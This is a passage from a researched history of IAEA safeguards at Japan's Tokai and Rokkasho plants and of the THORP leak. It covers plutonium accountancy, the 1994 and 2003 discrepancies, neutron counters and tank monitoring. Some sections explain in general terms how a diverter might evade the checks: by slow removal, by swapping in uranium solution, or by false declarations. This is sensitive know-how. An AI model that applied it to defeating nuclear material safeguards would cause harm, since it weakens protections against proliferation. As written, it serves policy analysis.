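Tokai was a comparatively easy place to try the method. Its reprocessing plant extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel between 1977 and early 2003, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That averages less than 300 kg a year. With a 1 per cent error, even a single balance over an average year would have detected a loss of about 9 kg. Good results at Tokai would not show that the method works at Rokkasho, where the planned flow is nearly thirty times as large.

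Ehinger and Johnson date the first studies of near-real-time accountancy to 1978 and its regular use to 1991. They report that it let inspectors evaluate the monthly MUF sooner, but that inspectors found the software awkward to use and the results regularly needed interpretation and follow-up.

The IAEA's own account, Richet's *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), gives a later date for the reprocessing plant. Richet writes that the IAEA introduced the method at four plants on the site: the main MOX fuel plant in 1999, the reprocessing plant in 2000, an older fuel and research plant in 2007, and the plant that converts plutonium solution to powder in 2014. The two dates for the reprocessing plant may refer to different versions of the system, since the plant was shut from 1997 to 2000 and could have restarted with a new one. Richet presents the method as a way to pick up early changes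 in a plant's figures so that analysts can decide what to look into. He also writes that standard accountancy alone would not give high confidence in timely detection at any of the four plants.

### The missing 206 kilograms

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plutonium extracted at Tokai since the plant opened was 206 kg short, but denied that anyone had illicitly removed any (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The shortfall equalled 25 significant quantities and about 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had handled.

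The 206 kg was the cumulative shipper/receiver difference up to September 2002, not MUF. This difference is the gap between the reactors' estimates and the plant's first measurements. On 1 April 2003 the science ministry (MEXT) published a revised account, *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, which explained 147 kg of the gap.

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Stuck to the emptied fuel tubes, which the plant had underestimated | 12 kg |
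| Radioactive decay in storage before 1994, which the accounts had ignored | 29 kg |
| Undissolved particles that went directly to the waste tanks | 106 kg |
| Left unexplained in detail | 59 kg |

The largest entry resembles the case of the filtered samples at Karlsruhe. Before the solution reached the input tank, it passed through a filter that caught undissolved fuel. Workers washed the filter, and the wash liquid went to the high-level waste by another route, so the plutonium in it never passed the point where the accounts began. The ministry worked out the amount from analyses of the waste tanks and of waste the plant had already turned into glass.

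The remaining 59 kg is about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed. The ministry considered this reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations, and said that the IAEA had confirmed the revised values. Lyman questioned how anyone could state the corrections so precisely when plutonium in fuel tubes and liquid waste is so hard to measure. His objection has some force for the 106 kg, which depends on sampling tanks of waste. The 29 kg is less doubtful because plutonium-241 decays at a well-known rate, though the figure still depends on how much the fuel contained at the start.

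Correcting the accounts took years. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks. In 1998 the IAEA told the Japanese authorities that the results differed from the operator's declarations, but it remained confident throughout that nobody had diverted material. The ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long and that it should respond faster in future.

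Near-real-time accountancy could hardly have detected the missing 106 kg, because its balance starts at the input tank and this plutonium bypassed that tank. Inspectors found the discrepancy by sampling a place where the records showed little plutonium.

### The leak at THORP

Two years later, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in Britain, one of the few plants as large as Rokkasho, lost track of a similar amount much faster. On 20 April 2005, a camera inspection found that about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe onto the floor of a shielded cell. The liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* adds that the leaked volume was 3.5 times what the tank at the end of the pipe could hold, and that the leak had lasted at least eight months.

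The pipe probably broke from fatigue because the suspended tank it was attached to swayed whenever its contents were stirred, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. The official explanation for the delay concerns people more than statistics. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) says that operators failed to monitor the process indicators. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the operating company's inquiry found a "new plant" culture in which nobody expected THORP to leak. A court later fined the company £500,000.

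Accountancy did help detect the leak. Several of the safety indicators were faulty, and Lyman notes that the plant's safeguards department saw the first sign of trouble, an abnormal shipper/receiver difference, in March 2005. It took another month to establish that there was a leak.

Lyman was harsher, calling an earlier claim by the plant's owner, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a bluff. In 2001, BNFL staff had written in a joint paper with officials of Euratom, the European inspectorate, that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system provided overall balances and was not designed to track material on "a more real time basis". Lyman also pointed out that Euratom, which had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA, could run its own tests on the plant's data and apparently noticed nothing sooner.

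The system may have worked as intended, because the leaking pipe fed one of the tanks where the plant first measures its plutonium. A system that starts counting at those tanks would miss anything lost on the way to them, as at Tokai. BNFL didn't mention this in its statement, however. Whatever the system covered, nobody was trying to hide the leak, whereas someone diverting plutonium would also have tried to keep the records consistent.

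### What the critics and their opponents agree on

Miller wrote his 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, for the Nuclear Control Institute. According to Lyman's summary, Miller argued that the IAEA should treat its detection goals as standards of performance, and that it could not meet them at large plutonium plants. He named three improvements that might change his mind: smaller errors in the chemical process area, weekly near-real-time accountancy, and better measurement of plutonium in waste.

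Lyman went through the list fifteen years later and found little progress. The expected error was unchanged, and the leak at THORP made him doubt that near-real-time accountancy could work as promised. New neutron counters worked well on pure material but much less well on dirty, uneven waste. He also cited plutonium stuck to the glove boxes of Tokai's fuel plant, which had caused another discrepancy that lasted for years.

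Lyman also thought that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports do. But at a plant with a σ of 80 kg, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent of yearly balances would reduce the detectable loss only from 263 to about 199 kg.

The IAEA's officials maintained that they were meeting their inspection goals and that large plants could be safeguarded. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that both sides could be right, because an inspection goal is largely a list of tasks, such as which records to check and which measurements to take, and inspectors can complete them all without being able to detect the loss of 8 kg. For a time the IAEA also had a separate standard for what accountancy could detect, based on the 3.29 σ formula. Lovett says the standard was 250 kg for a plant of Rokkasho's size, and that the IAEA chose not to tighten it in the mid-1980s to avoid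 penalising operators who measured well. The revised criteria of 1991 omitted the standard, and Lyman suspected that dropping it had helped to hide an embarrassing number.

The arithmetic is not really in dispute. Ehinger and Johnson, who defend the IAEA's work at Rokkasho, write that people had always recognised that the available measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of one significant quantity at a commercial plant. They answer that accountancy is one of several layers of safeguards. Someone removing plutonium would also have to get it past the seals and cameras, use a route that inspectors missed when they checked the design, and avoid disturbing the tank levels recorded by process monitoring.

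This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a large plant can't be safeguarded, because Miller's calculation covers only the balance. But there is no figure like 263 kg for the layers. Ehinger and Johnson give no overall probability of detecting a diversion, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one, since it would depend on what the diverter knew and how inspectors reacted to small oddities. Lyman also points out that the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards named full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most important reason for its success, and that a state that wanted to divert plutonium would not cooperate fully.

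The balance is still worth having at a large plant, even though it is poor at detecting a loss of 8 kg. Cameras and tank gauges can show that something moved, but not that all the plutonium is still there. Even with a σ of 80 kg, a yearly balance would almost certainly reveal a loss of 400 kg, so a diverter would have to keep to smaller amounts, which the other layers must catch.

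## 1988 to 2005: unattended measurement at the Tokai MOX fuel plant

Frequent balances require frequent measurements, which inspectors can't easily take at a plant where robots handle the plutonium. The IAEA faced this problem at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, an automated fuel fabrication plant on the same site as the Tokai reprocessing plant. The Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), which later became part of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, built the fuel plant in 1987 to supply two fast reactors, the experimental Joyo and the larger prototype Monju.

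Fuel for these reactors contains far more plutonium than MOX for ordinary reactors. *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities* gives a plutonium content of 20 to 32 per cent and 7 to 9 kg of plutonium in each Monju assembly, which is about one significant quantity. According to *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, the plant could make about 5 tonnes of MOX a year containing 1 tonne of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New TRU Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (2007) puts the capacity at 40 tonnes, but assigns about 35 of those to a second line for other types of reactor. Its figure of 4 tonnes for the fast-reactor line is close to the operator's 5 tonnes.

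### Robots on the line

MOX powder arrives in canisters, each holding up to four cans, and a crane lowers the canisters into a storage pit. When the plant needs powder, machines inside glove boxes blend it and make it into pellets, which go to an automated store. Other machines then seal the pellets in thin rods, called fuel pins. A Joyo assembly has 127 pins and a Monju assembly 169. Each finished assembly goes into a protective steel capsule about 5 metres long.

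At an older plant, an inspector could choose a can and have it carried to a counter. Menlove (2019) explains in *Unattended Safeguards Systems for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF) in Japan* that the containers at Tokai fitted the robots and could not easily leave the line, and that people generally could not be in the fuel-handling area while the plant was running. The operator's computer automatically collected accounting data from each transfer, but the inspectors needed their own measurements.

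PNC and the US Department of Energy therefore agreed to develop counters that would fit into the production line, and Los Alamos National Laboratory designed them. Because the robots always put the same kind of container in the same position, the built-in counters could be more accurate than the portable ones inspectors used elsewhere.

### From neutrons to grams

Nearly all of these instruments used passive neutron coincidence counting, which measures the neutrons that plutonium emits by itself. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. Other nuclei emit alpha particles, which can free single neutrons when they hit light atoms such as oxygen. The counter separates the two sources by measuring how often neutrons arrive almost together.

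The detector surrounds the container with polyethylene slabs, which slow the neutrons, and tubes of helium-3 gas inside the slabs register them. Some neutrons arrive together by chance, so the electronics estimate these accidental pairs and subtract them, leaving the pairs that come from fission.

Almost all the spontaneous fission comes from plutonium-238, plutonium-240 and plutonium-242. Plutonium-239, usually the most abundant isotope, contributes very little. The counter therefore gives the mass of plutonium-240 that would produce the same signal:

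plutonium-240 effective mass = 2.52 × plutonium-238 + plutonium-240 + 1.68 × plutonium-242

To calculate the total plutonium from the effective mass, the inspector needs to know the isotopic composition. *Advanced Material Accountancy Glove Box Assay System for Process Material at PFPF* (Maruyama, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2001) includes calibration data for a powder container that held 1,693 g of plutonium. The plutonium was 1.09 per cent plutonium-238, 24.19 per cent plutonium-240 and 4.10 per cent plutonium-242. The formula gives an effective share of 33.8 per cent, or 573 g. An inspector who assumed a share of 30 per cent would calculate a total of about 1,910 g, more than 200 g too much.

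An operator could exploit this by replacing some plutonium with a smaller amount that was richer in plutonium-240, which would leave the neutron signal unchanged. Inspectors check for this with a gamma-ray spectrometer, since each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. Maruyama and colleagues say that inspectors usually calculate with the operator's declared composition because it is more precise than the gamma-ray measurement, which they use to verify the declaration.

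The neutrons also cause further fissions in the container, so a large amount of plutonium gives more pairs per gram than a small amount. The counter measures the rate of all neutrons and the rate of pairs. The analyst can use these to calculate both the plutonium mass and the multiplication from further fissions, provided the proportion of neutrons produced by alpha particles is known. In clean oxide, this proportion can be calculated from the isotopic composition, but moisture and additives containing light elements change it.

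For this reason, Maruyama and colleagues calibrated the counters separately for blended powder, recovered powder, pellets and scrap. On one counter, the calibration line for scrap was about 25 per cent steeper than the one for pellets, so using the wrong line could cause an error of about that size.

Dirty scrap was a separate problem at the Tokai site. Lyman cites press reports from the mid-1990s that put the plutonium in the site's scrap at 100 to 150 kg. A neutron counter developed for scrap measured the heavily contaminated part with a precision of only 10 to 50 per cent, while the international standard was 4 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, the uncertainty in 150 kg is 15 kg, nearly two significant quantities. The IAEA wanted PNC to purify the scrap so that a laboratory could analyse it accurately. In 1998 the two sides agreed on a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform.

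### Counters and cameras along the route

The designers put instruments at the entrance and exit of the plant and at several points between them.

| Place | Instrument | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Powder store | Canister counter | Canisters of up to 10 kg of plutonium |
| Glove boxes on the pellet line | Material accountancy glove-box counter | Powder, pellets and scrap in transfer containers |
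| Outside the glove boxes | Movable hold-up counter | Plutonium left in the boxes and equipment |
| Pin store | Pin counter | Trays of up to 24 fuel pins |
| Assembly store | Capsule counter | Finished assemblies in their capsules |
| Waste area | Drum counter | Waste in 200-litre drums |

The canister counter came first, in 1988, and Nagatani and colleagues call it a pioneer among unattended assay systems worldwide. An overhead manipulator lowers the canister into a ring-shaped detector on a transfer cart. The detector counts neutrons while the cart carries it and the canister several metres to a camera, which photographs the canister's number. A separate sensor records whether the canister is entering or leaving the store. Inspectors can therefore learn which canister moved, when and in which direction, and calculate its plutonium content from the neutron data, without being there.

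The equipment could store data for up to a month, so inspectors could collect it on their monthly visits. The detector and electronics cabinet had seals, the cables were in plain view and cameras watched the equipment. Inspectors could also test the whole system with a small source of californium-252, which emits neutrons at a known rate. The detector continuously recorded the neutron background in the room, so plutonium moving nearby would leave a trace, which gave inspectors a partial check on the cameras.

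Menlove, Miller and colleagues (1993) reported in *Safeguards Instrumentation for Continuous Unattended Monitoring in Plutonium Fuel Fabrication Plants* that no failures caused a loss of inspection data in the first three years. Repeated measurements of the californium sources agreed to within 0.1 per cent over two years, which shows that the counters were stable but not that they were free of bias. Both results come from the people who designed and used the equipment.

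Finished assemblies were the easiest to measure, because their composition was well known. Los Alamos had calibrated the capsule counter in the United States on assemblies from another fast reactor, and the 1993 paper put its accuracy at better than 1 per cent. A systematic error of 1 per cent would still amount to 10 kg over a year's output of 1 tonne.

Waste drums are harder to measure because the waste absorbs and slows neutrons by an unknown amount. To correct for this, the drum counter briefly placed a californium source beside the drum and measured how much the contents changed the source's signal. According to the same paper, this reduced the errors from the waste material about tenfold.

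In August 2000, the plant installed two improved glove-box counters. They detected 11.1 and 9.8 per cent of the neutrons from a test source, compared with 6 per cent for the old model. Each also had its own gamma-ray spectrometer, which could check the material's composition at the counting station. Until then, workers had to move the container to a sampling glove box, take out a little material by hand and have it measured in the analytical laboratory. When Maruyama and colleagues described the system in 2001, inspectors still had to attend its measurements, and the IAEA had not yet installed the cameras for unattended use.

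Cameras covered the two stores, one for incoming powder and one for finished assemblies, so inspectors on their monthly visits reviewed the images instead of measuring the stored items again.

After years of development, the operator upgraded the canister counter in 2005 to send its data to the inspectors' office. The operator and Los Alamos had reported on field trials in 2002. Durst and colleagues write that by 2007 many of the plant's counters and cameras could send data to the IAEA's regional office in Tokyo. Inspectors could then examine a transfer soon after it happened instead of waiting for their next visit, but they still had to visit the plant to check the material in the glove boxes.

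### Plutonium dust in the glove boxes

The instruments worked best on material in standard containers, but fine powder also settled on the equipment and in cracks and corners. This hold-up grew much faster than PNC had expected. According to Lyman, the operators noticed it soon after the plant started up in 1988.

PNC and Los Alamos developed a counter to measure the hold-up, which Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues (1990) described in *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility*. Two large detector slabs stand on either side of a glove box, and a lifter moves them to scan the whole box. In 1993 Menlove and colleagues reported that calibrations for boxes with very different equipment varied by only about 5 per cent. They concluded that inspectors could now treat the hold-up as verified inventory, with a sample number for each box, and that this would remove a large source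 of uncertainty.

The hold-up became a public dispute in May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, announced that about 70 kg of plutonium at the plant was unaccounted for and called for a shutdown. Lyman, who later wrote the fullest account of the case, gives the figure as about 69 kg, or more than eight significant quantities.

*PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor that quoted Japanese officials, reported that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes. PNC had expected each box to hold about 1.5 kg, but three together held 43 kg. If the total was 70 kg, the other 14 averaged just under 2 kg, so most of the excess was in those three boxes. Officials admitted that they had known of the problem since 1988 and that the accumulation had risen sharply in the past year.

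Japan denied that anything was missing. In Britain, Hansard (1994) records a minister citing an IAEA press release of 25 May, which said the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing or unaccounted for. This is hard to reconcile with Lyman's description of the same 69 kg as material unaccounted for (MUF). If one accepted the hold-up measurements as good enough, the plutonium in the dust counted as inventory inside the glove boxes; otherwise it was MUF.

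Nuclear Monitor put the official measurement error at 10 per cent and reported that some engineers thought it could be 15 per cent, the figure Lyman uses. If these are standard deviations, the uncertainty in the 69 kg was about 7 or 10 kg. To rule out a loss of 8 kg with 95 per cent confidence, the standard deviation would have had to be below 4.9 kg, or 7 per cent. The 5 per cent that Menlove and colleagues had reported would have been low enough, but it covered only the variation in calibration between boxes, not every error in measuring dust whose exact location was unknown.

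The IAEA had asked PNC to cut open the boxes, take out the plutonium and analyse it in a laboratory. According to Lyman, PNC resisted until the Institute made the dispute public, then agreed to shut the plant down and recover the material.

North Korea, which was in its own dispute with the IAEA over plutonium, cited the case in a complaint that the IAEA circulated. It accused the agency of making an issue of a tiny amount in North Korea while defending a formidable amount in Japan. Jinzaburo Takagi, a leading Japanese critic of nuclear power, made a similar comparison, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reported that even he doubted the material had left the plant. In Japan, inspectors could at least go to the glove boxes every month and measure them again.

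PNC removed and cleaned the old boxes and installed new equipment designed to collect less dust, replacing eight boxes on the pellet line. The operator later set up a separate facility to take old boxes apart with a robot arm and plasma cutters and recover the powder inside. According to Lyman, PNC announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg. He puts the cost at 100 million dollars but gives no source. An official said in 1994 that replacing a single box cost tens of millions of dollars, so Lyman's figure is plausible but perhaps low.

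The clean-out is the best evidence that most of the plutonium had been in the boxes all along. It also left much less hold-up to measure. A 15 per cent error in 10 kg is 1.5 kg, which is too small to hide a significant quantity. Removing the dust probably helped PNC more than another improvement to the counter would have.

### The monthly inspection

Under the system that Nagatani and colleagues describe, inspectors carried out 11 interim inventory verifications a year. Each took two days and 14 person-days of inspection, which made 154 person-days a year in total. The full physical inventory verification took three days and added about 25 person-days, though Asano and colleagues give about 30. The yearly total of about 180 is less than a fifth of the roughly 950 that the formula in paragraph 80 allows for a plant handling a tonne of plutonium a year. It isn't clear how much of this reduction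 came from the instruments, because the plant had them almost from the start and there is no earlier figure for comparison.

The inspections stopped the plant for 25 days a year, and the operator's staff spent more than twice as many person-days supporting them as the inspectors spent carrying them out. Before each monthly visit, workers partly cleaned out the line and put the material into containers in an intermediate store, leaving only hold-up in the glove boxes.

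Inspectors measured a random sample of these containers. Asano and colleagues list the accepted chance of missing a diversion as 80 per cent at a monthly visit and 10 per cent at the yearly one. The monthly sample therefore only had to give a 20 per cent chance of detecting that a significant quantity was missing.

Inspectors can measure far fewer containers if the target for the chance of detection is low. Suppose there are 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, so a diverter has to empty eight of them to get 8 kg. An inspector would have to measure 17 containers for about a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one of the eight, but only six for a chance of about 20 per cent.

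Under near-real-time accountancy, the inspectors calculated the MUF for the pellet line each month, and if the result was acceptable they could reduce the sample to about a third. The 20 per cent target may already include this reduction, since lowering the chance from 50 to 20 per cent also cuts the measurements needed to roughly a third.

If the same eight containers stayed empty all year, 11 independent samples would have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But detection would take five visits on average, and the goal was to detect within a month. The monthly sample alone was therefore far from enough, and the IAEA also relied on the counters, the cameras and the balance.

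The cut also has a weakness because the balance depends partly on the operator's declarations. An operator who emptied a container but kept declaring it full would keep the MUF at zero, and the inspectors would then measure fewer containers. The inspectors' own counters on the line made this deception harder to keep up.

Measuring hold-up remained the most laborious part of the monthly check. The later version of the hold-up counter, the Super Glove Box Assay System, can detect when only part of the expected plutonium is missing. But it is heavy and bulky, measures slowly, and cannot be assembled and positioned safely without the operator's help.

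The IAEA has since introduced a smaller instrument, the Mini-slab detector, for the monthly checks at Japan's MOX fuel plants. It has two miniature neutron slabs and needs a quarter of the inspector-days. It measures plutonium mass only roughly and can reliably detect a loss only when most or all of the material is missing, which the IAEA considers sufficient for these checks. It also fits into tighter spaces, which will matter more as parts of the plants begin decommissioning.

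## 1987 to 2026: the monitoring system built into Rokkasho

When the IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, it had no comparable plant to use as a model. It had learned to inspect reprocessing at Karlsruhe and Tokai, but Japan wanted Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about eight times as much as Tokai. The closest precedent was Barnwell in South Carolina, where the United States built a plant for 5 tonnes a day in the late 1970s and US laboratories tested new instruments. But a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and Barnwell closed in 1983.

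### The LASCAR forum

Many people outside Japan doubted that the IAEA could safeguard a plant this large. In 1988 a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing) began to work out how it might do so. Ehinger and Johnson write that the forum brought together more than 50 specialists from France, Germany, Japan, Britain, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA. It ran until 1992, and Japan paid most of the cost.

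According to Johnson and Ehinger, LASCAR agreed with the critics that measurements alone could not detect the loss of a significant quantity in time, and it recommended supplementing them with other evidence. It said the IAEA should see the design early, close the material balance every few days, record the process continuously with unattended instruments, and have its own laboratory on the site. Where inspectors could not easily reach the material again, they should use two separate containment and surveillance systems so that they would not have to remeasure it.

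The forum also wanted inspectors to share instruments with the operator to save money and space, provided the inspectors could authenticate the data. Sharing saved less than the forum expected, and Ehinger and Johnson say that some measures cost more and were more technically difficult than it had foreseen.

The IAEA set up a project office for Rokkasho in 1991. The office had five heads in fifteen years, and its team grew to about 35 people. The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the costs.

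### Operations as declared

Under the approach that emerged, inspectors verify how the plant runs as well as how much plutonium it holds. JNFL declares its schedules, operations and quantities, and inspectors check these declarations against their instrument records. If the two agree, inspectors have more reason to trust the declared quantities. The IAEA called this assurance of "operations as declared", and Johnson and Ehinger describe process monitoring as the "center piece" of the approach.

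The solution that leaked at THORP contained about 1.9 grams of plutonium per litre. At that concentration, 8 kg of plutonium takes up about 4,100 litres. Removing that much from a tank would lower the level, which makes level monitoring attractive. Later in the process, the plant concentrates the solution. At an assumed 200 grams per litre, the same 8 kg fits into 40 litres, so the gauges there have to be much more precise.

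A slow diversion is harder to detect at either end. Someone taking 22 grams a day, enough for 8 kg in a year, would need to remove only 11 litres of the dilute solution each day, or about a tenth of a litre of the concentrated one. Process monitoring is therefore much better at detecting sudden losses than slow ones, and the material balance has the same weakness.

Inspectors also check whether the plant is separating neptunium, which is present in spent fuel and could also be used in a weapon. JNFL declares where in the process the neptunium should go, including how much should end up in the waste, and inspectors compare this with what they find in samples.

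### From the pool to the shears

The instruments follow the material through the plant, starting at the spent fuel pools. *Integrated Monitoring and Reviewing Systems for the Rokkasho Spent Fuel Receipt* (Yokota, Ishikawa and colleagues, 1998) describes the system there. The pools hold about 3,000 tonnes, or 12,000 assemblies. At the busiest times, a cask would arrive every day, bringing the total to about 1,000 assemblies in three months.

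A machine lifts each assembly out of its cask under water and moves it through a narrow canal lined with pairs of radiation detectors. Spent fuel gives off both neutrons and gamma rays, while empty fuel boxes and used absorber rods give off only gamma rays, so the detectors can distinguish fuel from scrap. The order in which the detectors' signals peak shows which way the assembly moved.

A strong signal also triggers a video recorder. The recorder normally saves one frame every three minutes from an underwater camera, but after a trigger it saves five per second. A ten-minute transfer would produce about 3,000 frames instead of three or four. The faster recording stops after a set time so that a faulty detector can't use up the tape.

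The radiation signal, the video and JNFL's declaration then give inspectors three records of the same event. Software lines them up in a table and labels each row reconciled, partially reconciled or unreconciled. The times must agree within a set margin, and the declared direction must match the direction the detectors recorded. When the records in a row don't match, the inspector can open the relevant graph or video directly from the table.

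The system did not work entirely as designed. In *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities*, Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007) reported that its radiation measurements did not work optimally for verifying the fuel. Several of the team had been engineers on the IAEA's Rokkasho project, so they knew the equipment well and had little reason to disparage it. Even a perfect version could only confirm that an object was a spent fuel assembly, not measure the plutonium inside. Durst and colleagues listed a method for measuring that plutonium first among the things inspectors still needed.

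Four more units, each combining a camera with radiation detectors, monitor the assemblies on their way to the shears. A radiation-resistant camera on each line monitors the cutting. But inspectors have to use the operator's cameras, which the IAEA has not authenticated, to read the serial number just before the shears destroy it.

### Ninety-two vessels

Once the fuel has dissolved, inspectors rely mainly on the levels in the tanks. The gauges work with bubbling tubes, as at West Valley. With two tubes ending at different heights, a computer can work out both the density of the liquid and its level:

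density = pressure difference between the tubes ÷ (9.81 × vertical distance between their ends)

level above the deeper tube = pressure at that tube ÷ (9.81 × density)

Suppose the tubes end half a metre apart and their pressures differ by 6,370 pascals. The liquid's density is then about 1,300 kg per cubic metre. If the pressure at the deeper tube is 25,500 pascals above that in the air space, the liquid stands 2 metres above the end of that tube. A calibration curve for the tank converts this level into a volume.

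Inspectors have their own precision gauges on the 12 most important vessels. Ehinger and Johnson report that these gauges achieved a volume uncertainty of ±0.05 per cent during commissioning, or half a litre in a tank holding 1,000 litres. For another 80 vessels, inspectors receive a copy of the signal from the operator's sensors. Most of these sensors are ordinary industrial pressure gauges, but some are thermometers or neutron detectors on the extraction equipment.

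The figure of ±0.05 per cent is impressive, but it covers only the volume. The concentration still comes from a sample, and if it has an error of 0.3 per cent, the combined error is:

√(0.05² + 0.3²) = 0.304 per cent

Even a perfect volume gauge would hardly improve on this. Durst and colleagues wanted instruments that could measure concentration in the process line to within 1 per cent, and wrote that nobody could monitor a reprocessing plant remotely without them.

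### Matching one tank with the next

Software analyses the readings from all 92 vessels, starting with each tank separately. An accountancy tank is filled, mixed, left to stand for sampling and then emptied, and each step leaves a recognisable pattern in the pressure record. The software compares the record with reference patterns and raises an alarm if they differ, for example because the level drops between sampling and emptying.

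It then compares tanks with each other. In this invented example, the operator declares a transfer of 3,000 litres from tank A to tank B, and inspectors accept a difference of up to 30 litres.

| | Tank A | Tank B, normal transfer | Tank B, loss on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume before | 4,000 litres | 500 litres | 500 litres |
| Volume after | 1,000 litres | 3,485 litres | 3,385 litres |
| Change | −3,000 litres | +2,985 litres | +2,885 litres |
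| Difference | | 15 litres | 115 litres (alarm) |

The 15 litres may still be in the pipe or be measurement error, but the 115 litres need an explanation. The inspectors at Karlsruhe made the same comparison by eye, but Rokkasho has too many tanks and transfers for that.

The comparison would miss the theft if someone took plutonium solution from a tank and replaced it with the same volume of uranium solution at the same density, because the level and density would both look right. Inspectors could detect the switch only by having a sample analyzed in the laboratory, so the software can help them decide where to look but can't replace that analysis.

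It isn't clear how well the software works on a busy plant. In 2007 Durst and colleagues wrote that its automatic analysis was not fully in place and that inspectors still had to work through a lot of data by hand. Two years later, Ehinger and Johnson called the software "highly developed" and said that inspectors used it routinely. Ehinger was an author of both reports, so the software probably improved between them. But the main tests with spent fuel were over by 2009, so the improved version had little moving solution to analyse.

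### Powder, canisters and the store

The plant makes its MOX powder, which is about half plutonium, in glove boxes, where tank gauges are of no use. Inspectors instead use 142 neutron detectors mounted on the boxes. A computer combines their readings to calculate how the plutonium is distributed among the boxes, so it can estimate the inventory without stopping the line.

The same detectors track the powder as it moves and measure how much remains after a clean-out. At Tokai's fuel plant, inspectors had to move a heavy counter from box to box to measure what remained. Staff calibrated the new system by putting known amounts of plutonium into the boxes. The detectors count all neutrons, not only those that arrive in pairs, so the calculation depends on the powder's composition, which inspectors take from the solution used to make it.

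The plant puts the powder into cans and loads three cans into each canister. Each canister goes through the same shielded station twice, first empty and then full. On the first pass, a camera reads its number and a scale weighs it. On the second, the station weighs it again, to better than ±0.042 per cent, and counts its neutrons in two rings of detectors with different amounts of moderator. Comparing the counts from the two rings allows a correction for moisture, one of the things that complicated the measurements at Tokai. Three gamma-ray detectors, one for each can, check the isotopic composition JNFL declared.

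Repeating this measurement would mean taking the canister back out of the store, so neutron counters and eight cameras track it along the corridors to preserve the result. The store has the two separate systems that LASCAR recommended. One consists of two cameras covering the storage pits. The other has a seal on the back door, a camera that reads the canister's number, and neutron detectors at the hatch, the unloading position and the personnel door.

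The second system also protects against failures that affect all the cameras at once. If the lights went out, the cameras in both systems would show nothing, but the neutron detectors would still register plutonium passing the hatch or the door, and the seal would still show whether anyone had used the back door.

The checks on uranium are simpler. Inspectors choose bottles of the product at random, weigh them and measure their enrichment with portable equipment. Cameras and seals then cover the storage bays.

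### What leaves as waste

Tokai's missing plutonium showed how much could go astray in waste, so Rokkasho has instruments on all its major waste streams. They face the problem that spent fuel waste contains little plutonium but is highly radioactive. For most of this waste, the instruments count neutrons from curium-244, another element in spent fuel, and inspectors calculate the plutonium indirectly:

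plutonium in the waste = curium in the waste × (plutonium ÷ curium in the dissolved fuel)

The method works only if the waste contains plutonium and curium in the same ratio as the dissolved fuel. If the waste has twice as much plutonium per gram of curium as the dissolved fuel, the result is half the true figure. Durst and colleagues called the assumption of a constant ratio "open to question". Ehinger and Johnson note that specialists still disagreed over whether it held for undissolved fuel stuck to the cut tubes, and describe most of these waste measurements as only semi-quantitative.

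Inspectors also have to be sure that a glass canister really contains glass. The IAEA stops safeguarding plutonium in glass because recovering it is impractical. Water slows neutrons down, so the instrument compares the numbers of slow and fast neutrons to show that there is no liquid inside. Detectors at different heights confirm that the canister is full, and inspectors use cameras to make sure that nobody sends the same canister through twice.

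### Checking the plant before the cells closed

The tank readings depend on the calibration curves, and conclusions about transfers depend on the pipes running where the drawings show them. Inspectors could check both properly only before the plant became radioactive. Durst and colleagues say the IAEA's design information verification took about ten years and continued until the plant started up with spent fuel in 2006.

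The operator's control system covers hundreds of vessels. The IAEA decided that slightly fewer than 100 mattered for safeguards and sorted them by importance.

| Importance of the vessel | What inspectors did during calibration |
|---|---|
| Highest | Fully inspected three calibration runs |
| Intermediate | Watched at least one run and recorded their own data |
| Lower | Used the operator's data to work out their own calibration equations |

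In a calibration run, workers pour known amounts of liquid into the tank from a measuring vessel and record the pressure after each addition. Ehinger and Johnson call the work "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive". For the first calibration, workers often set up the measuring vessel inside a cell that later closes. After that, they have to send the liquid in from an accessible corridor, often through different pipes, so the new results may not be directly comparable with the first ones. Ehinger and Johnson recommend building permanent calibration equipment into future plants.

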